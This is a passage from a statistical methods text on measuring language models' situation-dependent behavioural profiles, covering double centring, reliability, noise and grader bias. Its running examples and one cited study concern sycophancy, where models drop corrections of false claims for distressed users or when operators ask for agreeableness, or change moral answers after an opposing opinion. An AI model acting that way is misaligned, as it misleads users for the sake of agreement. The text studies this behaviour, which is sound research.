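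Suppose Models A, B and C score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40 under distress on one set of scenarios, and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 on another. Across models, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.50. The individual consistencies are 0.25 for both A and B, and 1 for C, so the instability comes from A and B changing places.

### Removing what most models share

The pattern that Models A, B and C have in common makes any two of them look alike. To find what is peculiar to each model, a researcher can use double centring. She takes a model's rate in a class, subtracts the model's own mean and the class mean over the reference panel, and adds back the grand mean:

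d_mk = p_mk − p̄_m − p̄_k + p̄.

Here p_mk is the rate of model m in class k, p̄_m is that model's mean rate, p̄_k is the mean rate of all the models in class k, and p̄ is the mean of the whole table. The class means form the normative profile, and the d_mk values form each model's distinctive profile. With the three invented models as the reference panel, p̄ is 0.50 and the results are as follows.

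| | Casual chat | Claimed expertise | Distress | Operator asks for agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative profile | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model A, distinctive | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Model B, distinctive | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model C, distinctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, Model A's value for claimed expertise is 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.10. The steep drop in its last column disappears because all three models share it. Model C has no distinctive profile because it differs from the average only in elevation.

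The raw profiles of A and B correlate at 0.80, but their distinctive profiles correlate at −1. Each raw profile is the sum of its mean, the normative pattern that most models share (0.30, 0, 0, −0.30), and a distinctive part. The normative pattern contributes 0.90 to the raw correlation and the distinctive parts contribute −0.10, so the high raw correlation comes entirely from the shared pattern.

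Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, calls this the normativeness problem and argues that researchers should evaluate similarity together with normativeness and distinctiveness. Normativeness, the similarity between one profile and the normative profile, is 0.95 for Models A and B and 1 for Model C. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, warn that profiles are easy to misread unless researchers separate the sample means from an individual's deviations from them. Those deviations still include the individual's elevation, which double centring also removes.

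A raw correlation can also mislead in a stability test. Suppose a researcher measures Model A again and gets Model C's rates. The two raw profiles correlate at 0.95, so she might report a very stable shape even though Model A no longer treats experts and distressed users differently and has lost its distinctive profile.

The same mistake can make a prediction look better than it is. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that someone can form a fairly accurate impression of a stranger just by assuming the stranger is like most people. Someone who knew only the normative profile in the table could predict Model A's profile with a correlation of 0.95.

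*The Correlates of Similarity Estimates are Often Misleadingly Positive* (Wood and Furr, 2015) describes a related problem. Studies often find that people who are more similar to others have better outcomes. But the average profile also tends to be desirable, so people close to it may do better because they have desirable traits rather than because they are similar to others. The same problem would arise if a study found that language models with profiles like a well-regarded model's are also more helpful.

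Raw model profiles can be very similar. In Fu and Shi's data, the correlations between the 12 models' answers ranged from 0.27 to 0.91, and 48 of the 66 were above 0.7. Fu and Shi conclude that the models have almost the same personality profile. But they did not subtract the average answer to each statement, so we can't tell from their correlations whether the models also differ in consistent ways. Some of the agreement may come from their instructions, which told every model to present itself as an ideal candidate for a software job and suggested high scores for statements about teamwork, learning and solving problems. Each model answered only once, so we also can't tell from the data which differences would recur.

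Centring matters most when there is a strong common pattern. In Carlier and colleagues' data, people usually rated positive emotions higher than negative ones. Earlier work by Carlier and others found that raw Pearson correlations were high for all couples at all moments, which made it hard to tell similar partners from dissimilar ones. The invented table also has a strong common pattern, which accounts for 82% of the variation among the 12 rates. Differences in elevation account for 12%, and the distinctive profiles for 6%.

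The distinctive part of a profile is the model-by-situation interaction, plus measurement noise. In *Profile Analysis of Multivariate Data*, Bulut and Desjardins describe the interaction using a plot with one line per group. If the lines are parallel, the groups differ only in level and there is no interaction. They recommend testing for parallel lines first, because levels are simplest to compare when the gap between groups is the same everywhere.

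Double centring can make a weak response to situations look like an unusual one, because it subtracts the full normative pattern from every model, including models that follow the pattern only weakly. A model whose centred profile is (0.15, 0, 0, −0.15) has the normative shape at half strength, but double centring gives it a distinctive profile of (−0.15, 0, 0, 0.15). Regressing the model's profile on the normative profile separates the two cases. The slope, here 0.5, measures how strongly the model follows the common pattern, and the residuals, here all zero, show any departure from it.

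### The reference panel changes the answer

A distinctive profile describes a model relative to the other models in the panel, so it can change when the panel changes, even if the model itself does not. Suppose a researcher replaces Model B with a near copy of Model A, perhaps a later version from the same developer. Two of the three models now correct experts more often than distressed users, so that difference becomes part of the normative profile. Model A's distinctive values shrink from 0.10 and −0.10 to about 0.03 and −0.03. Model C, which had no distinctive profile, now has one of about (0, −0.07, 0.07, 0).

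Psychologists also have to choose a reference group. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracted separate averages for men and women, because what is typical can differ between them. A researcher could similarly compare a Gemini model with other Gemini models or with models from many developers. The first comparison shows how the model differs from the rest of its family, and the second also shows what the family has in common. If half the panel comes from one developer, its models will make up much of the norm. Averaging within each developer first and then across developers prevents this.

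Double centring also makes the models' distinctive profiles add up to zero in each class. With two models, the profiles are always exact opposites, unless both are zero. With M models whose distinctive profiles have equal scatter, the average correlation between them is −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5 for three models and about −0.09 for 12. So the correlation of −1 between Models A and B overstates how much they differ. They do treat experts and distressed users in opposite ways, but the correlation is exactly −1 because Model C, the only other model in the panel, matches the average exactly.

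Leaving a model out of its own norm doesn't solve this, because it only multiplies the model's distinctive profile by M/(M − 1). A better solution is to compare the models with a separate panel that includes none of them. For a test over time, the researcher should also keep the same versions of the panel's models and the same normative profile for each set of prompts. Otherwise an update to other models could change Model A's distinctive profile even if Model A stayed the same.

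### When the scale creates an interaction

Rates can't go below 0 or above 1, which can make profiles look different in shape. If an update lowered every rate by 0.20, Model A could show the full drop in all four classes. Model C's rate is only 0.10 when the operator asks for agreeableness, so that rate would stop at 0 and part of the pattern would be lost.

Differences between situations can shrink well before any rate reaches 0% or 100%. The logit of a rate p is ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds that the behaviour occurs. Suppose a model corrects 50% of false claims in one situation and 90% in another, and an update raises both rates by one logit. This multiplies the odds in each situation by about 2.7, so the rates rise to 73% and 96%, and the gap between them falls from 40 percentage points to 23. The update seems to have affected the two situations differently when the rates are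 compared as percentages, even though it shifted both equally on the logit scale and left the pattern there unchanged.

The right scale depends on the purpose. If a developer wants to know how many more false claims users will have corrected, the change in rates matters, and by that measure the update helped much more in the first situation. If she wants to know whether the update affected something that both situations share, the logit scale may fit better. Cronbach and Gleser warned in 1953 that the units of the scales in a profile are generally not comparable, and that a similarity index is a relative measure. Their warning also applies to grades from a judge model, since the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

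Some interactions don't depend on this choice. Model A corrects experts more often than Model B does (0.70 against 0.40) and distressed users less often (0.50 against 0.60). No transformation that preserves the order of the rates can make the two models' profiles parallel. If one model has the higher rate in both situations and only the size of the gap changes, a transformation may make the gaps equal.

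Repeating the double centring on logits confirms this for the invented models. The distinctive profiles of A and B still correlate at −0.91, but Model C's distinctive profile, which was zero on the original scale, becomes (−0.09, 0.13, 0.14, −0.18) in logits. The evidence that A and B respond differently is therefore much stronger than any claim that C has no signature. A Spearman correlation between raw profiles is the same on both scales because the logit preserves the order of the rates, but it may differ after double centring.

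Logits are infinite when the observed rate is 0 or 1. A common remedy is to add half a reply to the count of successes and half to the count of failures, but the adjusted logit then depends partly on the number of replies. A model that corrects all of 20 false claims has an adjusted logit of 3.7, while one that corrects all of 200 has 6.0, although the observed rate is 1.00 in both cases. Writing scenarios on which most models score well away from 0 and 1 is a better solution.

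### Matching the index to the question

| Question | Index |
|---|---|
| Does the model show the behaviour as often overall? | Difference in elevation |
| Do its rates vary as much between situations? | Difference in scatter |
| Does it put the situations in the same order? | Spearman correlation of the raw profiles |
| Do its highs and lows keep their relative sizes? | Pearson correlation of the raw profiles |
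| How far apart are the actual rates? | D² or the root-mean-square difference |
| How closely do the profiles agree overall, on a scale from −1 to 1? | Double-entry intraclass correlation |
| How typical is the model's pattern? | Correlation with the normative profile |
| Does what sets the model apart from others recur? | Correlation of its two distinctive profiles, with a fixed reference panel |
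| Which models changed their relative position in a situation class? | Asendorpf's individual consistency |

To support a claim that a model has a stable signature, a researcher needs to report the correlation between its two distinctive profiles. The researcher should also report the scatter of those profiles, because a pattern can recur perfectly and still change the model's rates by only one or two percentage points. A developer who needs the rates to stay the same after an update should check the root-mean-square difference, then the elevation, scatter and shape terms to see what changed.

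## How can noise imitate a distinctive profile or hide a real one?

The rates given for the invented Models A, B and C were their true rates. A researcher can only estimate such rates from a limited number of replies. When she subtracts each model's mean and the normative pattern from her estimates, the remainder contains sampling error as well as any signature.

### The parts of a score

Write the score of model m in situation class k on run r as

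y_mkr = μ + a_m + b_k + c_mk + e_mkr.

Here μ is the grand mean, a_m is the difference between the model's elevation and μ, and b_k is the effect of situation class k on all the models. The interaction c_mk is the model's true distinctive value in that class. The error e_mkr is the part of the score that would change on another run. If a corrected claim scores 1 and an uncorrected one scores 0, the error variance of a single reply is p(1 − p), where p is the model's true rate. This is 0.25 at a rate of 0.50 but only 0.09 at 0.90, so noise is greatest in the middle of the scale.

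With one run per cell (one model in one situation class), the data contain only the sum of c_mk and e_mkr. If Model A lets a distressed user's mistake stand in that run, the researcher can't tell whether it usually does so or just happened to this time. The same limit applies to *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven language models score each company transcript once for qualities such as sentiment. About a third of the variation remained after they separated out the effects of transcript and model. They note that this remainder combines noise with real differences in how particular models read particular transcripts.

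Repeated runs separate the two. The researcher squares the distinctive values in her table, adds them up and divides by (M − 1)(K − 1), where M is the number of models and K the number of classes. With n runs per cell, the expected value of this observed interaction variance is

σ²_c + σ²_e / n,

where σ²_c is the true interaction variance and σ²_e the error variance of a single run. She can estimate σ²_e from the differences between runs in the same cell and subtract its share.

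Real data show how much the number of runs matters. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten language models to describe an alien creature under six different prompts, 30 times per prompt. Three judge models counted how many of ten biological features, such as locomotion, differed from those of Earth animals. The published means and standard deviations give an observed interaction variance of 0.84. The average variance between runs in each cell (one model with one prompt) is 2.08, so noise contributes 2.08/30, or 0.07, of the observed 0.84, and the true interaction variance is about 0.77. About 92% of the observed interaction variance should therefore recur in a new set of runs, compared with 27% if each cell had only one run.

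Part of the AlienBench interaction is a ceiling effect. When one prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth's as possible, every model scored at least 8.68 out of 10, so models that were far apart on other prompts had little room to differ on this one. Each condition also used only one prompt, so the 92% applies only to those six prompts.

### A false signature

Suppose several models are identical and correct false claims at a rate of 0.50 in every situation. With 10 runs per cell, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. Two measured rates will differ by 0.30 or more about 26% of the time. Across four situation classes, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates will average about a third. A researcher could easily read the profile of one of these identical models as "firm with experts, soft with distressed users" and another's as the opposite.

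The table for Models A, B and C would be weak evidence if it came from 10 runs per cell. Its interaction variance is 0.0067, while noise alone would produce about 0.02 on average. The most interesting contrast seemed to be between Models A and B. Model A's correction rate is 0.20 higher for experts than for distressed users, while Model B's is 0.20 lower. These two differences are 0.40 apart, but with 10 runs per cell the standard error of that gap is 0.31. With 100 runs per cell the standard error would fall to 0.10, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

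### A hidden signature

Now suppose that the models do have stable signatures, with an interaction variance of 0.010. The typical distinctive value is then about 0.10 above or below zero, which is large enough to matter to users. The reliability of the measured values is

σ²_c / (σ²_c + σ²_e/n).

With rates near 0.50, it depends on the number of runs as follows.

| Runs per cell | Error variance | Reliability |
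|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.0006 | 0.94 |

Reliability is also the correlation to expect between two equivalent measurements. With 10 runs per cell, two sets of distinctive values from the same models would correlate at only 0.29, even if the models' true rates had not changed. A researcher who took this correlation as a measure of the models' stability would wrongly conclude that they had hardly any signature.

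Reliability also depends on how much the models in the panel differ. If they all come from one family and respond alike, σ²_c is small, and the coefficient is low however carefully the researcher measures. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) kept an automated grader's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the graded answers differed in quality. One common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A study should therefore report the estimated variances with the coefficient, so readers can see whether a low value comes from large errors or from similar models.

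For the same reason, a strong effect that all the models share, such as the drop when the operator asks for agreeableness, does not guarantee a measurable signature. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology, where some laboratory tasks produce a robust effect on average but do not reliably tell individuals apart.

### Few situations make a correlation uninformative

With five situation classes, the correlation between two profiles must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, however many runs there are. With four classes it must exceed 0.95, and with twenty, 0.44. These thresholds assume that the values are independent and roughly normal. If the true correlation over many situation classes were 0.80, the correlation measured in a study of five classes would still fall below the threshold more than half the time.

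A researcher with ten models and five classes can pool the models and correlate all 50 distinctive values from one measurement with the 50 from another. Only 9 × 4 = 36 of these values are free to vary, because double centring makes them add up to zero for each model and in each class, but they still give her much more information than one model's five values do. However, the pooled correlation describes the panel as a whole, and one or two models with strong signatures can produce most of it.

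If the researcher only wants to know about the five classes she tested, she can compare each distinctive value with its standard error and check whether the new value agrees with the old one. She needs a correlation test only if the five classes are meant to represent many others.

### Splitting one dataset in two

A researcher can estimate reliability without collecting a second dataset. In the split-half method, she randomly divides the replies in each cell into two halves, computes the distinctive profiles separately in each, and correlates them. Each half has only half the runs, so the result is too low for the full data. The Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 corrects for this:

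full reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

In the example with a variance of 0.010 and 10 runs, each half has five runs and an error variance of 0.05. The halves should correlate at 0.010/0.060 = 0.17, and the formula gives 0.33/1.17 = 0.29, which matches the reliability in the table.

The result of one split depends on which replies land in which half. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* (Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert, 2024) recommends making many random splits and averaging the results. The paper studied tasks in which people pull or push a joystick in response to pictures. The score is a difference between two differences in speed, for example how much faster a person approaches food than avoids it, minus the same figure for neutral objects. The contrast between Models A and B is also a difference between two differences. With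 30 people, 256 trials each and scores based on medians, a stable estimate required around 5,400 splits. Using more splits reduces the effect of how the data happen to be divided, but it adds no new data.

They also found that the estimate was more accurate when each half contained about the same number of trials for every stimulus. For a language model, this means dividing the runs of each prompt evenly between the halves. If one half contains most of the runs of an unusually hard prompt, the halves are not equivalent measurements.

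When signatures are weak, some splits will give negative correlations. The Spearman–Brown formula exaggerates these, sometimes to impossible values below −1. For example, it turns −0.40 into −0.80/0.60 = −1.33. Kahveci and colleagues got better results by averaging the correlations first and then applying a modified formula that adjusts negative values by the same amount as positive ones. The modified formula would turn −0.40 into −0.57.

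The researcher has to compute the reliability of the score she will interpret. Kahveci and colleagues criticise studies that analyse differences between average reaction times but report the reliability of the averages themselves. The averages almost always have a reliability above 0.90, but the differences may be much less reliable. Similarly, a high split-half correlation for raw rates is not evidence that the signatures are reliable.

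### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise also lowers the correlation between profiles that really are different, such as those from a model before and after an update. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows this with real psychological tasks. The researchers made the tasks less reliable by keeping only part of the data, then recomputed the correlation between tasks, and repeated this 1,000 times. At low reliability, the observed correlations were on average lower than the true ones.

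Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy),

where r_xy is the observed correlation between the two profiles and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. Suppose the true signatures before and after an update correlate at 0.80, and each measurement has a reliability of 0.29. The observed correlation should then be about 0.23, and dividing by 0.29 recovers roughly 0.80.

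But the formula magnifies the sampling error in the observed correlation. If chance raises the observed value by 0.10, the corrected value rises by 0.35, to more than 1. At a reliability of 0.80, the same error would shift it by only 0.125. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation with realistic values from tests of how well people hold back an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. The correction is therefore most unstable when reliability is low, which is also when it is most needed. A researcher who uses it should also report the uncorrected value, and give the corrected one a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities. If that interval runs from 0.3 to above 1, she needs more runs.

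### Comparing the result with chance

A permutation test shows how large a correlation to expect if the two profiles were unrelated. The researcher keeps one distinctive profile fixed, shuffles the situation labels of the other many times, and counts how often the shuffled version correlates with the fixed profile at least as highly as the real one does. With four situation classes, only 24 orders are possible, so even a perfect match can't give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04.

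To test whether models have distinctive profiles, a researcher can compare the true pairs, each model's first and second profiles, with mismatched pairs that join one model's first profile to another model's second. The mismatched pairs keep the normative pattern that the models share, so only what is peculiar to each model can make the true pairs more similar. Shuffling the situations of raw profiles would destroy the normative pattern too, and a model that behaves exactly like the average would then appear to have a highly significant profile. Wright and Jackson's comparison of people with random strangers used the same idea as the mismatched pairs. With three models, there are only six ways to pair the profiles, which is too few for a useful test.

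A result can also beat chance without being very stable. When Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen reworded their basic prompt, the model rankings agreed more than chance would predict in 23 of 30 comparisons, according to a permutation test. Only two comparisons reached the correlation of 0.9 that the researchers had set in advance as their standard.

A parametric bootstrap tests for an interaction. The researcher fits the statistical model above without c_mk, so that every language model has the same pattern and only the levels differ. She then simulates many datasets from this fit, with the same number of models, classes and runs as the real study, and computes the observed interaction variance in each. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a variance at least as large as the real study's. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) used 100 such simulations to check that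 differences in how models rate words exceeded chance.

The simulation needs realistic assumptions. The researcher has to choose between rates and logits, which can determine whether a difference counts as an interaction. She also has to decide whether to treat all replies in a class as interchangeable. Replies to the same scenario share its quirks, and if the simulation ignores this, she can mistake a reaction to one scenario for a signature.

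The number of tests matters too. A table of ten models and five classes has 50 distinctive values, and testing each at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a stricter test to study whether correcting for harshness changed how 12 language models, used as essay graders, ranked by agreement with human graders. The order reversed in 16 of the 66 pairs, with the largest reversal being 0.029 on the agreement scale. But when Sunkavalli repeatedly shuffled the corrections and recorded the largest reversal each time, values up to 0.107 were within the range of chance, so none of the 16 reversals was good evidence of a real change.

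### Errors that both halves share

All these methods treat error as something that changes between measurements, so they include any error that repeats in the signature. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the sampling of the questions themselves. The two variances add up to the total variance, but more runs reduce only the prediction noise.

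Suppose a study has one scenario per class. The models have no class-level signature, but they respond differently to the wording of individual scenarios, with a variance of 0.010. After 100 runs per cell, the split-half reliability will be 0.80, the same as for the real signature. Splitting by scenario instead of by run would distinguish the two cases, but it requires several scenarios per class.

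If every model receives the same scenarios, double centring removes the effect of a scenario that is hard for all of them, but the effect of a scenario that is hard only for Model A remains in that model's distinctive profile.

A fixed reference panel can also introduce a repeated error. Suppose a researcher measures the normative profile once, with five models and 10 runs each, and subtracts it from two measurements of a sixth model with 100 runs each. If all six models have a true rate of 0.50 in every situation, the sixth has no signature. But both of its distinctive profiles contain the same error from the norm, which has a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005. The sixth model's own error adds only 0.0025 to each. The two profiles should therefore correlate at about 0.005/0.0075 = 0.67. To prevent this, the researcher can collect enough panel runs to make the norm's error negligible, or use separate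 panel runs for each measurement.

### Graders that repeat their mistakes

Most studies use a language model to grade the replies, and part of the grader's error is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models score the same answers 50 times and found that measurement error made up 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's scores and 42% in GPT-4o-mini's. This random error adds to e_mkr and averages out over many graded replies.

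Other errors recur whenever the grader scores the same kind of text. Two studies that had several language models grade the same texts show how large these errors can be. Sunkavalli had 12 graders each score 977 Brazilian student essays three times. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven graders score the answers from 1,946 company earnings calls, and averaged their results over 13 measures.

| Source of variation in the scores | Sunkavalli | Boustanifar and Mansouri |
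|---|---|---|
| Differences between texts that graders agree on | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| Some graders are harsher overall | 16.7% | 33.4% |
| Graders differ over particular texts | 15.3% | 32.2%, including noise |
| The same grader differs between repeats | 7.8% | not separated |

Averaging three gradings of each essay would cut the last component in Sunkavalli's data from 7.8% to 2.6% and leave the rest unchanged. In the paper's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Calibrating the graders against human scores for 100 essays corrected their average harshness but reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points on a 1,000-point scale.

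Overall harshness is the least worrying of these errors for a situation profile, because a grader that lowers every score equally changes the elevation but not the distinctive profiles. Disagreement over particular texts is more dangerous. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but scored the risk at 0.00. Each grader may apply its own reading consistently, in which case asking it again won't reveal the problem.

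Grading errors can make a model's profile look distinctive when it isn't. Suppose Models A and B each correct 60% of distressed users' false claims, but the grader misses a third of gently worded corrections. If Model A always corrects distressed users gently and Model B never does, the measured rates will be 40% for Model A and 60% for Model B. The difference will recur in every run and every new set of scenarios, because the grader misses the same kind of correction each time.

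Repeated errors can raise a reliability coefficient. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists and compared its verdicts with the correct ones. The coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a list rank the answers, was 0.52 for both sets of verdicts. If the grader had made mistakes at the same rates but independently, the coefficient would have fallen to about 0.47. It stayed at 0.52 because the mistakes clustered within answers and questions, where they looked like real differences in quality. A normal-looking coefficient is therefore little evidence that the grader is right.

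Zhu concludes that a researcher needs correct labels or several versions of the grading instructions to learn anything about the grader itself. Varying the instructions shows whether their wording affects the verdicts, but checking whether the verdicts are right requires correct labels. For a profile study, people should check replies from every model in every situation class, since a grader can be accurate overall and still fail for some combinations of model and situation. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

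Using several graders from different developers also helps, though more with rankings than with absolute levels. The average of Boustanifar and Mansouri's seven graders reached a reliability of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures for ranking the calls, but on only five for the scores' absolute levels. A bias that all the graders share would remain.

### Situations chosen because they looked striking

A researcher can also create a signature by choosing situations after seeing the results. Suppose she tests 20 situation classes with 10 runs each on a model whose true rate is 0.50 in all of them. The highest measured rate will be about 0.80 on average and the lowest about 0.20. If she reports only these two, the model will seem to respond strongly to situations.

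Splitting the same data in half afterwards does not reveal the mistake. If she keeps the two highest and two lowest classes by their rates over all 10 runs, chance has probably pushed both halves in the same direction in each class. The halves will typically correlate above 0.5 even though there is no signature. She has to choose the classes from one part of the data and test them on replies she didn't use to choose them.

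Real signatures selected for standing out also tend to look smaller when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.29, a distinctive value of 0.30 should fall to about 0.09 on average, because most of what made it stand out was luck. A researcher who sees this drop after a model update could wrongly conclude that the update weakened the signature.

Grouping cases by a noisy score has the same effect. In Sunkavalli's essay data, the language models seemed generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, compared with the human scores. But essays with very low human scores have, on average, been scored too low by chance, so almost any other grader would rate them higher. Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays with two human graders each, grouped the essays by one grader's score, and compared the models' scores with the other grader's. The pattern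 held clearly in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last.

Researchers can also choose features of the score after seeing the results. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen found that one of their ten features, how the creature gets its energy, ranked the models almost exactly as the full score did (correlation 0.95). They caution that they picked this feature afterwards, using the same ten models, and that the result may not hold for other models.

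## Does the profile repeat when the same prompts are sampled again?

The simplest test of stability is to send the same prompts to the same model again. The weights, wording and settings stay fixed, so only chance can change the replies. Each possible reply to a prompt therefore has a fixed probability, and the measured rates will settle on the same values given enough independent runs. Researchers can use the test to learn how many runs this takes, and whether the recurring pattern is specific to one model or common to most.

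### Each run needs a fresh conversation

Runs are independent only if one reply can't affect another. Replies within a single conversation aren't independent, because the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much those earlier messages can matter. They used a questionnaire to ask 11 models what they intended to do in a task, then gave them the task in either the same conversation or a new one.

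One of the four tasks measured sycophancy as how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading an opposing opinion. Several models almost never changed their answers when the questionnaire was still in the conversation, but did so 75% to 100% of the time in a new conversation.

The researchers repeated this under 54 matched conditions per model, with varied settings and two versions of the questionnaire, one about judging independently and one about deferring when unsure. They correlated each model's results in the shared conversation with its results in separate ones. For sycophancy, the correlation was −0.96 for Qwen3-235B, −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1. The averages over all 11 models were as follows.

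| Task | Correlation for questionnaire answers | Correlation for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 |

These figures show that a model's earlier answers can change its later ones, so 30 answers from one conversation don't count as 30 separate runs. They don't show that a model behaves in opposite ways in two identical fresh conversations, because only one of the two conversations compared here contained the questionnaire.

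Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found a similar effect within a questionnaire, where a model's answers to one part evidently depended on whether it was also shown the others. They had language models answer a 68-item survey as real Lithuanian employees who had taken it, with each person's age, job and other characteristics in the prompt. In a test with five models, sending the survey in three parts instead of all at once changed the scale scores by an average standardised difference of 0.24 to 0.35, depending on the model. With 12 parts, the difference reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick.

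Treating such answers as independent also makes the results look more precise than they are. If answers from the same conversation correlate at ρ, the average of m of them has a variance of

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m,

where σ² is the variance of a single answer. With ρ = 0.3 and ten answers per conversation, the term in brackets is 3.7. A hundred answers from ten conversations then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. Collecting more conversations makes up for this loss of precision, but it doesn't correct any shift that the earlier messages cause in the rate itself.

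A repeated request can also fail to produce a new run because researchers often store replies to save money and reuse them when a program sends an identical request. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė stored replies too, so they gave every request in their repeat test a new random seed. Without the new seeds, their program could have returned the stored replies, and every model would have appeared perfectly stable.

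### Repetition at temperature zero

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time unless small numerical differences between calculations change it.

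Getting the same profile again at temperature zero is not evidence that the sampled behaviour is stable. Suppose that one choice at the start of a reply decides whether a model corrects a false claim. A model that corrects the claim in 55% of sampled replies will always correct it at temperature zero, and one that corrects it in 45% never will. A difference of 10 percentage points becomes a difference of 100, and it repeats on every run. Because the runs do not vary, the error variance in the reliability formula is zero, so the reliability is 1 as long as the models' patterns differ at all.

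A slight change in the prompt can also have a large effect on an answer at temperature zero. Suppose a model rates a word on a five-point scale and gives a probability of 0.40 to the answer 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5. Its sampled ratings average 3.85, but at temperature zero it always answers 3. If a slight change in the prompt moves the first two probabilities to 0.37 and 0.38, the sampled average rises by only 0.03, while the answer at temperature zero changes from 3 to 4.

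Kriegmair and Wulff found that, for all ten models they tested, the average of five sampled ratings of a word matched human ratings better than a single rating at temperature zero did. The correlation was 0.032 higher on average. Some improvement is expected, because an average of five ratings can fall between whole numbers, as the averaged human ratings do. Kriegmair and Wulff say that temperature zero makes results easier to replicate, but they did not test whether it does, because they collected only one rating per word at that setting.

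If an answer is a single token and the provider returns the model's token probabilities, a researcher can calculate the average answer directly instead of sampling. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this for the seven models that allowed it, and the results correlated at 0.999 with averages over sampled answers. The method doesn't work for open-ended replies, because whether a model corrects a claim, for example, may depend on hundreds of tokens.

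### Ten models rate 107,083 words

The largest study of repeated sampling is also Kriegmair and Wulff's. They had ten open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 psycholinguistic norms, which are scales that psychologists have used to collect people's ratings of words. The norms include how pleasant, concrete or funny a word is, how closely it relates to morality, and whether people associate it with men or women. Each model gave every rating five times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation. After exclusions, about 74.9 million ratings remained.

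Kriegmair and Wulff then divided the variance of the ratings on each norm into the four parts described earlier, with words in place of situation classes. On average, word differences common to the models made up 32.1% of the variance, and the model-by-word interaction made up 16.9%. The remaining 51% came from differences in the models' overall levels and variation between runs. The interaction's share varied greatly between norms. It was 4.8% for pleasantness, 22.6% for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is) and 34.0% for gender association.

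We can estimate from these shares how reliably a model's deviations from the common pattern would repeat. For a norm with exactly the average shares, the worst case is that the whole 51% is variation between runs. Reliability would then be 0.169/(0.169 + 0.51), or about 0.25, for a single run and about 0.62 for an average of five runs. Both figures would be higher if part of the 51% came from overall levels. So even in the worst case, most of the pattern in a five-run average would recur, although a single run would contain mostly noise.

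Kriegmair and Wulff used a parametric bootstrap to test whether the interaction could be due to chance. For each norm, they simulated 100 datasets with no interaction. The estimate never exceeded 0.033% of the variance in these datasets, far below the observed shares. This rules out chance as an explanation, but with more than five million ratings per norm, even an interaction of only 0.1% would have passed the test.

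In their second test, they checked whether a model's deviations on one norm could be predicted from its deviations on the other 13. They compared the share of variance this prediction explained with the share explained when they used the other models' deviations instead. For every model, its own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance. Random errors in separate conversations would not predict one another.

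However, the ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, since explaining 2% of the variance instead of 1% would also give a factor of 2. Some of the norms are also closely related. The prompts for the five sensory norms differ only in the sense they name, such as sight or touch, so a model's reaction to the shared wording could carry over from one norm to another.

Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that the interaction is separate from response bias, but their analysis removes only a constant shift up or down the scale. As with double centring, a model that follows the common pattern but uses more or less of the scale than the others would still appear to have deviations of its own. Regressing each model's ratings on the common pattern would show how much of the 16.9% comes from differences in how much of the scale models use.

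### One wording for each norm

Each norm except pleasantness had one prompt wording. Pleasantness combined two different questions, one about how positive a word is and one about how negative it is. The measured interaction therefore combines a model's general response to a word with its response to the word in that particular prompt. Both recur in every run, so the five repetitions can't separate them, and more repetitions wouldn't help.

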